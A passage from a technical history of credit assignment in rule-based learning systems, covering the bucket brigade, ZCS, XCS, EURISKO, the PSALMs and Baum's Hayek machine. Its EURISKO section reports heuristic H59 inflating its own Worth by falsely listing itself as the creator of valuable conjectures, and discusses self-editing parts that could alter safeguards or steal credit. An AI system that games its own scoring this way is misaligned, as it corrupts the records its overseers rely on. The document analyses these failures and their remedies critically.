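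Wilson and David Goldberg reviewed the field's difficulties in *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems* (1989). One problem they stressed was that rules have to cooperate in a chain while the genetic algorithm makes them compete for survival. A strong rule at the end of a chain can crowd out the earlier rules it depends on. They suggested binding rules into corporations, groups that the genetic algorithm would copy or delete as a unit, so that a chain could not lose its first rule while keeping its last.

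Corporations also help against borrowed messages. Suppose H belongs to a corporation with its own copy of C, and Q belongs to another corporation with a separate copy. The first corporation earns 100 whenever the light is red. The second turns left on every green light and earns nothing, so it disappears, along with Q. Q could survive in the original system only because H's successes kept C, their common customer, rich. Smith tried a corporation scheme in his 1994 study, and his preliminary results supported the idea that larger groups make parasites easier to detect and remove.

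Grouping rules into corporations makes the search harder. A corporation of ten rules has far more possible versions than a single rule, and a good rule in a bad corporation is discarded with the others. If the groups grow until each contains a complete set of rules, the program ends up comparing whole strategies, which the payments were meant to avoid. A free rider can also survive inside a successful corporation, as long as it doesn't lower what the group earns.

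Others changed the payments themselves. Liepins et al. (1989), in *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, questioned whether the bucket brigade was adequate and tried two variants. The better one combined the bucket brigade with chunking, which treats several rules as one unit, and a method of averaging credit backwards. It improved performance on simple mazes in what they describe as limited experiments.

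None of this revived interest in Holland's full design. Free riders and broken chains are probably only part of the reason, since Bull also describes the system as complex.

### In defence of the bucket brigade

The bucket brigade still had supporters. Tom Westerdale, who had written about altruism in the scheme in 1987, defended it against growing criticism in *A Defense of the Bucket Brigade* (1989).

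The two-route example gives one argument for the defence. P does harm because it takes money out of C's room and pays none of it to B1. Suppose P had to pay B1 as well. C and P would still each earn 50 and end up bidding 50, but B1 would now receive both bids. It would then bid 100, beat B2 and take the robot to the right room. P would still be useless and just as rich, but it would no longer affect the decision.

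On this view the bucket brigade can tolerate free riders as long as every rule that shares in a reward also pays the rule that made the reward possible. The programmer has to build this requirement into the payments, because selection won't produce it. P pays 50 a turn whether the money goes to B1 or to the treasury, so riders that pay B1 have no advantage over riders that don't.

The common pool of bids that Bull describes as standard already does this, because all the winners of the previous cycle share the pool and P's bid reaches B1 automatically. The problem now arises one step earlier, among the rules that share the pool with B1. Suppose the genetic algorithm has made a second copy of B1, which is a good rule, and both copies act at the junction. They split the 100, so each ends up bidding 50 and loses to B2, which bids 60.

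Adding the copies' strengths together can fix this. In ANIMAT, Wilson grouped the matching rules by the action they recommended, and ZCS later updated the strength of each group as a whole. Two copies of B1 with strength 50 each then total 100, the value of their move. But a rule with a broad condition belongs to a different group in each situation where it applies, and it contributes the same strength to every group.

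## Rules that earn too much by being too general, and the accuracy remedy

After Wilson removed the message list, rules could no longer earn credit for messages that did nothing, but a rule could still earn too much by applying in too many situations. This fault remained in ZCS, the simplified system he published in 1994, and led him a year later to stop breeding rules according to how much they earn.

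### ZCS and its mazes

ZCS stands for "zeroth-level classifier system". It has no internal messages, no bids and no bonus for specific conditions. Bull and Hurst (2002), in *ZCS Redux*, describe how it works with Wilson's settings and 400 rules:

1. The program collects every rule whose condition fits the current input. These rules form the match set.
2. It draws one of them by lot, with odds proportional to strength, and carries out that rule's action. All the matching rules that propose the same action form the action set. (Experiments with the Hayek machine later tried this way of choosing winners.)
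3. Each rule in the action set pays a fifth of its strength into a bucket. The program discounts the contents by 29 per cent and divides the rest equally among the rules of the previous action set.
4. If a reward arrives, the program divides a fifth of it equally among the rules in the current action set.
5. Matching rules that proposed a different action lose a tenth of their strength.

The genetic algorithm runs about once every four steps and breeds from the whole population. If no rule matches the input, or only weak ones do, the program creates a matching rule with a random action.

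Wilson tested ZCS on Woods1, a grid of 25 cells containing eight trees and one piece of food. A simulated robot that moves at random needs 27 steps on average to reach the food, and the best possible average is 1.7. ZCS got down to about 3. Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, rebuilt the system and reproduced Wilson's results. On their own maze, Woods14, a tunnel of 18 cells with food at the end, ZCS did much worse, and they blamed overgeneral rules.

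### How an average hides a mistake

Suppose a robot meets two junctions equally often. At the first, turning left earns 1,000. At the second, turning left earns nothing and turning right earns 100. The rule "always turn left" therefore has an average strength of 500, while a specialist rule that turns right at the second junction has a strength of 100. If the strongest rule acts, the overgeneral rule always beats the specialist at the second junction, and the robot earns nothing there instead of 100.

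More experience doesn't correct this. With a learning rate of a fifth, the overgeneral rule's strength drops to 444 after each mistake and climbs back to 556 after each success, so it never comes near 100. The genetic algorithm is also about five times as likely to pick it as a parent as it is to pick the specialist. Once the overgeneral rule has driven out the specialist, the robot averages 500 per junction when it could average 550. The overgeneral rule is a parasite by the test at the start of this report, because the system would earn more if specialists took its turns.

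Tim Kovacs calls such a rule a strong overgeneral. It is wrong in some situations, yet stronger than a correct rule it competes with there. In *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* (2004), Kovacs describes these rules as the "Achilles' heel" of strength-based systems and shows that they depend on bias in the rewards, meaning correct actions earn more in some situations than in others.

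The condition is easy to derive for two equally common situations. Let the correct action earn R in the first and r in the second, and let the overgeneral rule earn w when it is wrong. It is stronger than the second specialist if

(R + w) / 2 > r

In the example, R only has to exceed 200. If every correct action earned the same amount, R would equal r, and the average could not exceed r as long as mistakes earned less.

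A programmer can sometimes prevent the problem by giving the same reward for every right answer. That doesn't work in a maze, where the discount itself creates the bias. With ZCS's discount, the last move to the food is worth 1,000, but a correct move five steps earlier is worth 180. A rule that makes the correct move next to the food but the wrong move at the earlier cell averages about 545, three times as much as the correct rule for that cell. Kovacs notes that all but trivial multi-step tasks have strongly biased values.

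### XCS: three numbers for each rule

Wilson's answer in 1995 was XCS, which breeds rules according to how accurately they predict their reward. This was partly a return to CS-1, which had heavily penalized rules that predicted too much reward. Holland later switched from accurate prediction to average earnings, which Bull considers perhaps the most significant difference between CS-1 and its successor.

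Each rule in XCS has a prediction p, which is the reward to expect from its action; an error ε, which is how far the prediction is typically off; and a fitness F, which governs the rule's chance of breeding. For each possible action, the program averages the predictions of the matching rules that propose it, weighted by fitness. It usually takes the action with the highest average half the time and explores by choosing an action at random the other half.

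The program next calculates a target P for the rules in the action set:

P = reward + γ × highest average prediction at the next step

XCS bases a rule's credit on the best action available at the next step, even if the robot tries another one. This is the update used in Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. ZCS instead passes back a share of the strength of whichever rules act next, so a poor exploratory move lowers the credit of the step before it.

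Bull and Kovacs, in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, set out the rest of the update. For each rule in the action set, with learning rate β:

1. Error: ε ← ε + β × (|P − p| − ε)
2. Prediction: p ← p + β × (P − p)
3. Accuracy: κ = 1 if ε is below a threshold ε₀, and otherwise κ = α × (ε₀/ε)^ν
4. Relative accuracy: κ′ = κ divided by the total accuracy of the action set
5. Fitness: F ← F + β × (κ′ − F)

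The program ignores errors below the threshold. Above it, α immediately lowers accuracy, and the exponent ν makes accuracy fall steeply as the error grows. This formula came after Wilson's original. Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown trace it through three versions in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*.

With a threshold of 10, α = 0.1 and ν = 5, the rules at the two junctions come out as follows:

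| Rule | Prediction | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 500 | 500 | 0.0000000003 |
| First junction: turn left | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Second junction: turn left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second junction: turn right | 100 | 0 | 1 |

The overgeneral rule now loses to a specialist at each junction, because each specialist predicts the result of turning left there more accurately. The rule that turns right does not compete with these rules for fitness, because it is in a different action set. At the second junction, its prediction of 100 only has to exceed the forecast for turning left, which is now close to 0.

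The third rule in the table recommends a worthless move, but XCS needs it. Without it, "always turn left" would be the only rule in the action set for turning left at the second junction, so its relative accuracy there would be 1 however large its error. The forecast for turning left would stay at 500, and the robot would keep turning left. XCS therefore tries to learn what every action earns in every situation, including the bad actions.

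The genetic algorithm in XCS at first chose both parents from the match set, but in 1998 Wilson restricted the choice to the current action set, or niche. The algorithm deletes rules from the whole population, mostly from crowded niches. A niche with a reward of 100 can therefore keep about as many rules as one with a reward of 1,000, and a strong rule at the end of a chain no longer crowds out the rules before it just by earning more.

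This arrangement also favours useful generality. If two rules are equally accurate, the one with the broader condition belongs to more niches and gets more chances to breed. Broader rules therefore spread, up to the point where broadening them further would make them inaccurate. Butz and colleagues later confirmed Wilson's reasoning with a formula that predicts how specific the population's rules become.

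### From money to forecasts

In Holland's design, strength served as money that rules paid to one another. XCS has no such payments. The program uses the prediction for the next step to correct the prediction for the previous one, without taking anything from the next step's rules.

XCS bases fitness on accuracy, and a rule that correctly predicts 0 is as accurate as one that correctly predicts 1,000, so being active when a large reward arrives gives a rule no advantage in breeding. Duplicate rules also don't distort the choice of route. In the earlier example of free riding on a shared reward, two copies of a good rule worth 100 bid 50 each and lost to a worse rule bidding 60. In XCS both copies predict 100, and the average of their predictions is still 100.

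Hoarding largely disappears too, because a rule has no savings to spend. If an action that used to earn 100 stops earning anything, the prediction of a rule proposing it falls below 20 after eight trials at a learning rate of 0.2. The rule's error also rises from the first trial, so any rule that predicts the new result better starts to replace it.

Rules still compete for fitness, which the action set divides among its members. A superfluous but accurate rule can take half of another rule's share and reproduce. It takes up space in the population without changing the forecast.

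### What the multiplexer tests

Researchers have tested XCS most often on the multiplexer, a puzzle in which some digits of the input give the position of the digit to report. In the six-digit version, the first two digits are an address and the other four are data. The address 10 points to the third data digit, so the rule "if 10##1#, answer 1" is always right. The rule ignores the other three data digits, marked #.

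*Exploiting generalisation symmetries in accuracy-based learning classifier systems* (Bull, 2014) reports results for the 20-digit version, which has about a million possible inputs. An ideal rule specifies five of the 20 digits. Right answers earned 1,000 and wrong ones nothing. YCS, a simplified XCS, reached perfect performance with 2,000 rules after about 60,000 trials, much the same as XCS with equivalent settings. Those trials could have covered at most 6 per cent of the inputs. With only 1,000 rules, YCS didn't reliably reach perfect performance in the time allowed.

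These results are good evidence that accuracy-based breeding finds useful generalisations. They are weaker evidence about strong overgenerals, because every right answer earns the same reward and Kovacs's condition is never met. Results on the smallest multiplexers are also weaker evidence for breeding, because Kovacs and Kerber, in *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, kept only the initial random rules and still achieved high accuracy on small logical functions of this kind.

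### Long chains, noise and hidden state

Mazes are a harder test, and XCS did badly in one called Woods14. Bull and Hurst report that even after Pier Luca Lanzi changed several settings in 1997, XCS needed about 250 steps to reach the food, against a best possible average of 9.5. It reached that average only when Lanzi added an operator that made inaccurate rules more specific. The operator pushed XCS towards a table with a separate entry for each situation, which gives up some of the benefit of general rules.

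Discounting is one reason for the difficulty. With a discount of 0.71, a correct move ten steps before the last one is worth 33, and a move in the wrong direction is worth 16. A rule that covers both cases at that distance predicts about 25, so its error is only 8, and XCS with an error threshold of 10 counts it as fully accurate. A lower threshold would catch this rule but would also penalise harmless variation elsewhere. Alwyn Barry found in 2001 that XCS loses early rules in long chains for this reason. Lanzi put more weight on the fact that some cells are rarely visited, which gives their rules few chances to improve.

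Rare exceptions can escape notice in a short task as well. Suppose a rule earns 1,000 in 199 cases out of 200 and nothing in the other. Its average error is just under 10, so an error threshold of 10 hides the exception completely. In Bull's experiments, uneven sampling was enough to stop YCS, with ordinary rules and a population of 2,000, from mastering the 20-digit multiplexer. Inputs with one answer were four times as common as those with the other.

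Random rewards create a different problem, because XCS can't separate the prediction errors they cause from those caused by excessive generality. Kovacs used this to design overgeneral rules that still have high fitness in XCS. Such rules arise when rewards vary more in some situations than in others, just as strong overgenerals arise when average rewards differ between situations.

Suppose a robot earns 0 or 200 at random for turning left in one room, and always earns 80 for turning right. Left is better, with an average of 100, but a rule that predicts 100 is off by 100 every time. In a second room, turning left always earns 40. A rule that turns left in both rooms predicts 70 and is off by only 65 on average, because the second room's reward never varies. With ν = 5, this general rule's accuracy is more than eight times that of the correct specialist in the first room. The general rule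 therefore pulls the forecast for left in that room below 80, and the robot turns right. Bull notes that ZCS has outperformed XCS in some kinds of noisy task.

XCS also has difficulty when two places look the same but require different moves, as with the walker at the two traffic lights. The reward for a move then varies with something that no condition can detect. Wilson proposed adding a small memory register that rules can read and change, and Cliff and Ross added one to ZCS. Lanzi and Wilson later obtained optimal or near-optimal results with a register in XCS. In more complicated mazes, XCS needed a larger register than the number of ambiguous places suggests.

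### The case for ZCS

Bull and Hurst argue that researchers gave up on ZCS too soon. Its division of rewards can suppress overgeneral rules without measuring accuracy. Evolutionary computing researchers call this fitness sharing. Rules that exploit the same source of reward divide it, so each rule's share shrinks as more rules use that source.

Suppose that 100 specialists turn left at the first of the two junctions and ten turn right at the second. Each specialist receives 10 points at its own junction. A new rule that always turns left also gets about 10 at the first junction, but nothing at the second. Its average is 5, half the specialists' average, so it breeds less. The right-turning rules at the second junction have a combined strength of 100, so the lottery there rarely picks the overgeneral rule.

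Bull and Hurst tested this reasoning in a mathematical model. The input was a single digit, and the correct answer earned 3,000 for one value and 1,000 for the other. An overgeneral rule that was right only for the first value averaged 1,504. Without sharing, the whole population converged on the rule that earned 3,000, leaving no rule for the other value. With sharing, correct rules for both values survived and the overgeneral rule disappeared.

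The result depended on the learning rate. When Bull and Hurst raised the reward for the overgeneral rule's mistake from 8 to 800, the full model still solved the task at a learning rate of 0.2, even if almost all the initial rules were too general. At 0.8, the overgeneral rule won. A high rate makes a rule's strength depend mostly on its latest reward, which hides the difference between a rule that always earns a small reward and one that alternates between success and failure.

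They then ran ZCS with new settings. In Woods1 it averaged about 1.9 steps while still evolving. With breeding switched off and the strongest action always chosen, it reached the optimal 1.7, whereas Wilson's settings gave 2.3 in the same test. In Woods14 it took about 20 steps while evolving and the optimal 9.5 with breeding off. Researchers usually report XCS results from this second kind of test, with breeding off, so comparing them with the original ZCS score of 3 in Woods1 exaggerates the gap.

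This is a strong reply to the claim that strength-based systems can't avoid overgeneral rules, but a weaker argument for using ZCS, because both maze results used a learning rate of 0.8, which failed in the model. A user would have to find suitable settings for each new task, and Bull and Hurst leave open how hard that is in general.

Neither design always adapts better when rewards change. ZCS keeps few rules for unrewarding actions. In Bull and Hurst's model, it took about 5,000 generations to adjust when a previously worthless action became the best one, compared with about 500 when the rules it needed were already common. Bull and Hurst expect XCS to adjust faster in the first case, because it already has a rule for the worthless action and only has to revise that rule's prediction. XCS would lose this advantage if the change made one of its general rules wrong and it had to evolve new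 ones.

### Classifier systems in 2025 and 2026

Breeding rules by accuracy became the standard approach in the field. By 2014 Bull described modern classifier systems as those that work this way, and most of the later designs he covers extend XCS. XCSF gives each rule a small formula, so the rule's prediction can vary with the input. UCS learns from examples with known answers and keeps only rules for the rewarded actions, which makes it faster than XCS on several standard tests. Martin Butz added some theoretical support in 2006 by showing that XCS can, with high probability, learn a certain class of logical functions in a reasonable number of steps.

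In 2025 and 2026, classifier systems are a small field within evolutionary computation, and much of the work is now called evolutionary rule-based machine learning, a broader term. They appeal mainly because people can read the rules, which is useful in data mining and safety-critical control. Neural networks dominate reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues went back to bids and payments in their economy of language-model agents, instead of rewarding accurate prediction.

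## EURISKO and the PSALMs, whose parts could change their own credit

Holland and Wilson fixed the procedure for assigning credit, so a parasitic rule in their systems could collect credit it hadn't earned but could not alter the credit records. Douglas Lenat at Stanford and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Munich wanted programs that would improve their own ways of learning, including how they decide which part deserves credit, so both gave the parts some power over credit.

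### Heuristics as editable records

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM altered and combined mathematical concepts, using 243 heuristics to choose what to try. It started from elementary set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers, but then found few good concepts. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that draws on interviews with Lenat, reports that 62.5 per cent of AM's concepts were good early on and below 10 per cent later. Lenat attributed the decline to heuristics that suited sets, when the program had moved on to numbers. AM could not change its heuristics, so he designed EURISKO to change its own.

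Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stores all its knowledge in units, which are records with named slots. Mathematical operations, weapons in a war game, and heuristics are all units, so a heuristic for improving concepts also works on heuristics.

In one of his examples, EURISKO had often used a heuristic called H12 successfully, and a second heuristic recommended generalising anything that had often succeeded. A third replaced an AND in H12's condition with an OR. The new version passed a quick test of relevance much more often, but it passed the full test no more often than before. EURISKO deleted the new version and generated several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, a ban on replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's condition, became permanent.

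Two kinds of slot recorded credit. The first, Worth, was a number from 0 to 1,000. For example, EURISKO lowered the Worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 after many simulated battles in which cheap armour made ships immune to them. Other things being equal, it chose heuristics with a higher Worth. The second, MyCreator, named the person who typed in a unit or the heuristic that produced it. Lenat kept such records so that the program could look for patterns, such as a heuristic whose products usually failed.

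Worth resembled strength in a classifier system, since it reflected a heuristic's past success and gave it priority for future turns. But heuristics did not transfer Worth to one another, and raising one heuristic's Worth did not require lowering any other's. Heuristics could also edit the Worth slots, like the rest of the system.

EURISKO was good at finding loopholes. It won the national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and 1982 with fleets that human players thought absurd. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit still left enough. Lenat called such finds loopholes and didn't mind them, because he wanted to win the tournament.

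### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what made it so valuable. They monitored it and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 was a parasitic rule, since it contributed nothing to any discovery. EURISKO favoured heuristics with high Worth, and H59 raised its own. Johnson writes that it had "learned how to cheat", but this didn't require a plan.

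The change that made EURISKO productive may also have made H59 easy to find. Lenat's attempts to breed heuristics failed for years because each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code that almost any change broke. He then divided the blocks among many specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and random changes often produced something that worked. H59, "If a new conjecture has high Worth, add this name to its creators", is a very short rule in such a language.

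Lenat found this kind of fault particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could have altered any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

The same openness caused a second mishap. In an experiment that Lenat called ill-advised, a heuristic arose that rated all heuristics made by the program as bad and recommended deleting them. That heuristic happened to be one of the first EURISKO deleted, which ended the problem.

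The evidence for H59 is thin. Lenat gives it one paragraph, without the text of the rule, the heuristics it came from or a date. He wrote H61 to H63 by hand for the Traveller work, which he began in June 1981, so H59 appeared before then if he numbered his heuristics in order. He also gives no formula for how a discovery raised its discoverer's Worth. The episode shows that a part could inflate its own score, but Lenat doesn't say whether H59 took running time from better heuristics or reduced the number of discoveries, so we can't tell how much harm it did.

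Later accounts all go back to Lenat, so they add little independent support. They differ only in small ways. In Johnson's version, H59 searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its own name in their MyCreator slots. In other retellings, it claimed credit for heuristics rather than for conjectures or concepts.

Lenat also intervened in the runs. During the Traveller work he reviewed the results about every twelve hours, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40 per cent. We therefore can't tell from his record what a population of self-editing heuristics would have become if left alone.

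In 2023, shortly after Lenat's death, programmers found source code for AM and EURISKO in a public archive of old files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. Others can now inspect programs that they previously had to take on trust or rebuild from the papers. The code helps to establish how the slots worked, but it doesn't confirm the story of H59. That would require the rule itself or a saved state from the run in which it arose.

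### An economy for EURISKO

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, treat EURISKO as an ecosystem in which heuristics compete for computing time. They proposed organising computing as a market, in which every resource has an owner and changes hands only with the owner's consent. EURISKO had no such protection, since any heuristic could rewrite any other. Their diagnosis of H59, however, is more about the supply of credit than its ownership. A heuristic could mark something as valuable, and doing so created a claim on computing time.

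Miller and Drexler compare computing time to Hardin's pasture, because almost all of the burden of one heuristic's use falls on the others. They also expected that a ban on direct self-reward would lead to indirect self-reward. Suppose heuristic J judges others and keeps giving high marks to heuristic A. If some variant of A sends part of its gains back to J, then J gains influence and gives A still more. They call this a kickback, and reasoned that it would evolve, but did not report a case from EURISKO.

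Their remedy was a currency that no heuristic could create. New money would come only from outside the system, as payment for results. Each heuristic would pay for its computing time and for other heuristics' services, and would charge its own users a fee that included a royalty for its creators.

Making the giver pay for each award deals well with kickbacks. Suppose J awards A 50 points and A returns 10. If awards cost nothing, J gains 10 points and A gains 40 each time, without limit. If J has to pay for the award out of its own money, it loses 40 points each time. Starting with 400, it has 40 left after nine rounds and cannot make another award. J can continue only if the pair earns money from outside.

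A fixed supply of money works less well against H59 itself. Suppose a discovery earns 90 points from outside, and its two real creators receive 45 each. If H59 adds its name to the list, each of the three receives 30. The total is still 90, so H59's share comes from the real creators, and H59 makes 25 points after paying 5 for computing time. If ten different pairs of heuristics make one discovery each, H59 ends up with 250 points, while none of the real creators has received more than 30.

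To stop H59, the system must also keep it from writing in other heuristics' records. Miller and Drexler's wider proposal would do this. Creators would agree beforehand on how to divide the royalties, and the programming language would prevent any part of the system from directly accessing another's data. But this is a rule about ownership, and it doesn't follow from their argument from conservation.

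They also criticized Lenat's protected meta-level. They thought it could end parasitism only if it contained everything that assigned value, which would leave a large part of the system unable to improve. Even that would not have been enough, because H59 falsified the record used to assign value rather than assigning value itself, so the record needed protection too.

It is hard to say how much the protection harmed EURISKO. H59 was one of its first products, so the protected code was probably in place for much of the later work, and the program went on producing useful heuristics. Lenat also reports that whenever EURISKO tried to modify its own control code, it produced a bug. Freezing part of that code may therefore have done less harm than Miller and Drexler feared.

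Miller and Drexler's economy would also need a reliable source of payment. In Traveller this is easy, because a simulated battle has a winner. In mathematics, EURISKO evaluated about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, but only a person could confirm those ratings. Miller and Drexler accepted this dependence on people and described human users as the final source of funds. They offered many of their conclusions as hypotheses to test by experiment.

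### The PSALMs and a fixed supply of credit

Schmidhuber had already designed a system with a fixed supply of credit. In his 1987 diploma thesis, he used EURISKO, neural networks and genetic algorithms as models. He proposed a program that would treat every problem as two problems, solving it and improving the methods used to solve it. The program would then improve its methods of improvement in the same way.

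The PSALMs were his proposal for such a program, in three versions. As in Holland's systems, agents bid for the right to act, and an agent that reaches a goal may receive a reward from outside. But as Kwee and colleagues describe them, PSALM agents can also build new agents, connect them, modify existing ones and transfer credit. The language the agents are written in can express any computation. The programmer doesn't permanently fix how the agents share a reward, because they are supposed to learn that too.

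An agent that can transfer credit could easily become another H59. If it can add 100 points to its own account without subtracting them anywhere, it has no need to solve problems. Schmidhuber therefore required every transfer to balance. Over any period,

total credit at the end = total credit at the start + outside reward − credit consumed

Agents can move credit around freely, but only reward from the environment increases the total. The same rule holds in Schmidhuber's neural bucket brigade, where credit enters as reward and leaks out through the input units (Schmidhuber, 1989, *A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks*).

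Holland's systems could break this equation in ordinary use, either by paying the full reward to every active rule, as in the 1987 patent, or by replacing a bankrupt rule with a new one whose starting money did not come from a treasury.

Suppose a useless rule A posts a message that four other useless rules respond to. Each of the four starts with a strength of 100 points, pays A a tenth of its strength every turn and earns nothing. After 22 turns it has paid A about 90 points, and the program replaces it with another useless rule that has 100. If the program created the four at different times, A receives roughly 16 points a turn. If A also bids a tenth of its strength, its strength settles at about 164 and its bid at about 16. A good rule that earns 15 points a turn bids 15 and loses to A, although neither A nor the rules that pay it have ever earned a reward.

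Here the new money arrives at a steady rate, so A's strength levels off. If each payment instead creates money in proportion to its size, A's strength grows without limit. Suppose two agents start with 100 each and trigger each other in a loop, and each pays the other a tenth of its money every turn. The table shows how much money each agent holds under three sets of rules.

| Turn | 12 points received for every 10 paid | 10 received for every 10 paid | The same, with 1 per cent consumed each turn |
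|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 | 200 | 100 | 70 |
| 100 | 724 | 100 | 37 |
| 200 | 5,248 | 100 | 13 |

After 91 turns of unbalanced payments, each agent in the loop can outbid a rule that earns 60 points a turn from real rewards. A new rule is at an even greater disadvantage, because it starts with 100 points and bids 10, while the agents in the loop bid 72 by turn 100 and 525 by turn 200. The inflation does damage because the new money goes first to the agents that create it. If all balances grew at the same rate, inflation would not affect which bidders win.

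Conservation stops the loop from growing, as the middle column shows, but doesn't end it. Two agents can pass the same money back and forth forever and keep the turns it buys. They run out only if acting uses up some of the money, so the exception for consumption matters as much as the ban on creating money. Miller and Drexler got the same effect by charging for computing time.

### Theft with the total unchanged

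Kwee and colleagues point out that PSALM3 didn't strictly enforce individual property rights, so an agent could take money from another and use it for a time in ways that didn't help the system as a whole. Such a transfer can take credit from the agent that earned it even if the total amount of money stays the same.

Suppose agent C makes the last move to a goal worth 100 points. It has saved 500 points, and every agent bids a tenth of its money. Agent T has no money, but its action transfers 300 points from C's account to its own, leaving the total unchanged. C can now bid only 20, while T bids 30 for the right to make a useless move. T wins four turns before its bid falls below C's, and the system misses 400 points of reward even though every payment balances.

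T has to spend what it stole to keep acting, so a single theft has a limited effect. But T can steal again whenever C has money. An agent that is good at reaching the goal then becomes a source of income for T, which can take more as the agent earns more.

Forbidding such transfers would be easy, but agents can also use them to correct bad payments. In the earlier example of the two rooms, the free rider P cut the income of B1, the rule that led to the better room, so the robot went to the worse one. An agent that moved P's 50 points to B1 after each run would correct this, but it would be doing to P exactly what T does to C. The transfers differ only in whether the loser had earned the money, which is what credit assignment is supposed to determine.

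T keeps what it steals, while the agent that makes the correction to help B1 gains nothing from the transfer and may have to pay for its turn. A system that ranks agents by their money will therefore tend to favour T over the correcting agent, unless some further payment rewards useful corrections. The agents would have to learn that payment too, and it could be stolen in the same way.

Kwee and colleagues describe theft as a possibility in PSALM3 but report no run in which it occurred. Schmidhuber's thesis included small experiments with a language that could extend itself, but they produced no concrete case of self-reference, and he judged the computers available to him far too weak to make one likely. The argument about theft therefore rests on the design. But H59 shows that a search over editable rules can find this kind of shortcut early. Baum later added property rights to conservation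 so that one agent could not simply empty another's account.

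## Baum's Hayek machine and its two rules, property and conservation

In Baum's Hayek machines, payments conserve money, as in the PSALMs. Everything of value also has one owner at a time, and another agent can get it only by buying it.

### Who owns the reward

Baum and Durdanovic trace the failure of Holland's systems to unclear ownership. When many rules are active at once, none clearly owns the reward, and free riders can profit as the herdsmen do in Hardin's tragedy of the commons. Baum and Durdanovic conclude that a change that makes one agent richer may make the system worse, so there is no reason to expect evolution to produce a useful system.

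This diagnosis fits the free riders well, but not Grefenstette's Othello-like example, where only one rule acted at a time and every payment had an obvious recipient. The bucket brigade failed there because a rule had the same strength in every situation. Clear ownership can't fix that, so Baum and Durdanovic needed a separate mechanism, a bid that each agent calculates anew for each situation.

The principles came from Miller and Drexler, whose remedy for parasitic heuristics in EURISKO was a currency that no heuristic could create. *Markets and Computation* (1988) extended this to a whole computer in which programs own and trade memory and processor time. Miller and Drexler observed that programmers had already reinvented property rights for data, since well-designed programs keep one part from tampering with another's contents. Processor time had no such protection, and many computers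 gave each running process an equal turn. With two processes, each gets half the time, but if one starts eight copies of itself, it and its copies get nine turns in ten. Miller and Drexler expected ownership and voluntary transfer to prevent parasites from evolving in this way.

They also pointed out that a programming language can make theft impossible, whereas laws in human societies can only punish it afterwards.

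Miller and Drexler imagined a market with many owners and many kinds of goods. Baum simplified this to a market with a single item for sale, the whole world.

### The auction

Baum and Durdanovic number their systems from Hayek1 to Hayek4. In Hayek3, which they described in 2000, each agent is a small program with some money, its wealth. One part of the program takes actions, and another calculates a number from the state of the world. The system solves a problem through a series of auctions:

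1. Every agent tries out its actions on a copy of the current world and calculates a number for the state they would lead to. This number serves as its estimate of what that state is worth.
2. The agent bids its estimate or its wealth, whichever is smaller.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner and takes over the world.
4. The new owner carries out its actions and collects any reward they bring.
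5. The program holds another auction, and the owner receives the winning bid.

The first winner has no previous owner to pay, so its bid goes to the world and leaves the economy, much as some bids in Holland and Burks's later design went to a treasury.

Suppose three agents bring a robot to food worth 100. A bids 85, B bids 90 and C bids 95. A pays 85 to the world and receives 90 from B, B receives 95 from C, and C collects the 100. Each makes a profit of 5. The bids between agents cancel out, so for any number of agents

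total profit = reward from the world − first bid

before tax. Here that is 100 − 85 = 15. An agent inserted into the middle of the sequence can't change this total unless it changes the reward or the first bid.

To try out every agent's actions in each auction, the program must be able to copy the world. Copying a puzzle is easy, but this would be hard with a real robot, which can't take back a move.

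### Birth, tax and removal

The economy starts with no money. A hand-written agent called Seed creates random programs, which can create others, until one happens to earn a reward. After that, every new agent needs starting capital, which Baum and Durdanovic set at the largest reward the system could earn, so a new agent can afford any sensible bid.

The capital comes from the agent's creator. In each auction, every agent with more than ten times the starting capital (here, 2,000) makes one mutated copy of itself and gives it 200. In return, the parent receives a tenth of the copy's profits plus a small fixed sum. Kwee and colleagues, who rebuilt Hayek4, set the wealth threshold for making copies at 1,000.

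Every agent also pays a tax of one millionth of a point for each instruction it executes. Losing bidders pay it too, because they must run their programs to calculate a bid. The tax serves as a price for processor time, but the programmer sets it. In *Incentive Engineering*, Drexler and Miller (1988) proposed auctioning each slice of processor time instead.

An agent stays in the system until its wealth falls below its starting capital, and whatever it has left then goes back to its creator. If a new agent starts with 200 points from its creator, pays 80 for the world and earns only 70, the program removes it at the end of the run and returns the remaining 190. Taken literally, Baum and Durdanovic's code also removes a newcomer that wins no auction in its first run, because tax leaves it just below its starting capital.

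Holland's systems kept a population of fixed size, so a weak but necessary rule could lose its place to the offspring of a strong one. In Hayek3 the number of agents varies, and one agent's success doesn't require the deletion of another, so an agent early in a chain only has to make a profit to stay in the population.

Hayek3 makes hoarding easier to avoid but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example, rule R had grown rich in the kitchen and kept bidding 100 to make a useless move in the hall. A rich Hayek3 agent can bid nothing in the hall, because its wealth caps its bid but doesn't determine it. But if its formula produces 100 in both rooms, it will keep bidding 100 until its money runs out. With a largest reward of 100 and a breeding threshold of 1,000, an agent at the threshold would last about ten turns, compared with sixteen for R.

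### The free rider at the auction

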